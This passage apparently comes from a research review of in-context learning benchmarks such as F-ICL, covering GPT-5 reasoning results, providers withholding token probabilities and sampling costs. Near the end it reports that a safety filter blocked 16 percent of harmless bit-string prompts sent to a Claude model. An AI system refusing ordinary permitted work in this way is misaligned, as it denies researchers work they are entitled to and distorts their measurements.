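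Gupta and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment that F-ICL lacks, in which they told GPT-5 that a three-state machine had produced the outputs and asked it to reason step by step. Its accuracy rose from 83.6 to 96.7 percent. Asking it to reason without describing the machine had made no difference. GPT-5 could therefore carry out the inference but had not worked out from the examples which hypotheses to consider. The description did not help GPT-4o, which scored 67.8 percent with step-by-step reasoning whether or not it was told about the machine.

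### Testing models that hide their probabilities

F-ICL's main measure requires next-token probabilities, which few providers of leading models still release. When Ozelim and Zenil checked in July 2026, OpenAI was the only one of four leading companies that provided them for its newest models, and only with reasoning switched off or reduced. Google had stopped providing them after Gemini 2.5, xAI's current models returned none, and Anthropic had never offered them. The researchers could therefore measure the accuracy of Claude models but not their fidelity.

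Some tests can use repeated samples in place of the model's probabilities. For a probability near 0.63, 100 samples give a standard error of about 0.05, and 1,000 give about 0.015. The continuation tasks in F-ICL use 1,736 different prompts, so 1,000 samples of each would require 1.7 million requests. The martingale test already uses sampled continuations, but the samples must follow the model's own probabilities. Many services let users adjust how random the sampling is, but current Claude models reject that setting.

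Sampling a model's outputs would not work for the test that Ghosh and colleagues used, because the test requires the probability of particular long strings. Under their grammar, one typical string has a probability of $0.5^{23}$, or about one in 8 million, so even a model that had learned the language perfectly would almost never produce it.

Accuracy is still measurable, but a provider's other systems can affect it. A safety filter blocked 16 percent of the induction prompts sent to Claude Fable 5, although they contained only strings of bits. The model's final accuracy was 89 percent with blocked prompts counted as errors and 99 percent on the prompts it answered. When the researchers sent the answered prompts again a few hours later, 14 percent of the answers changed.
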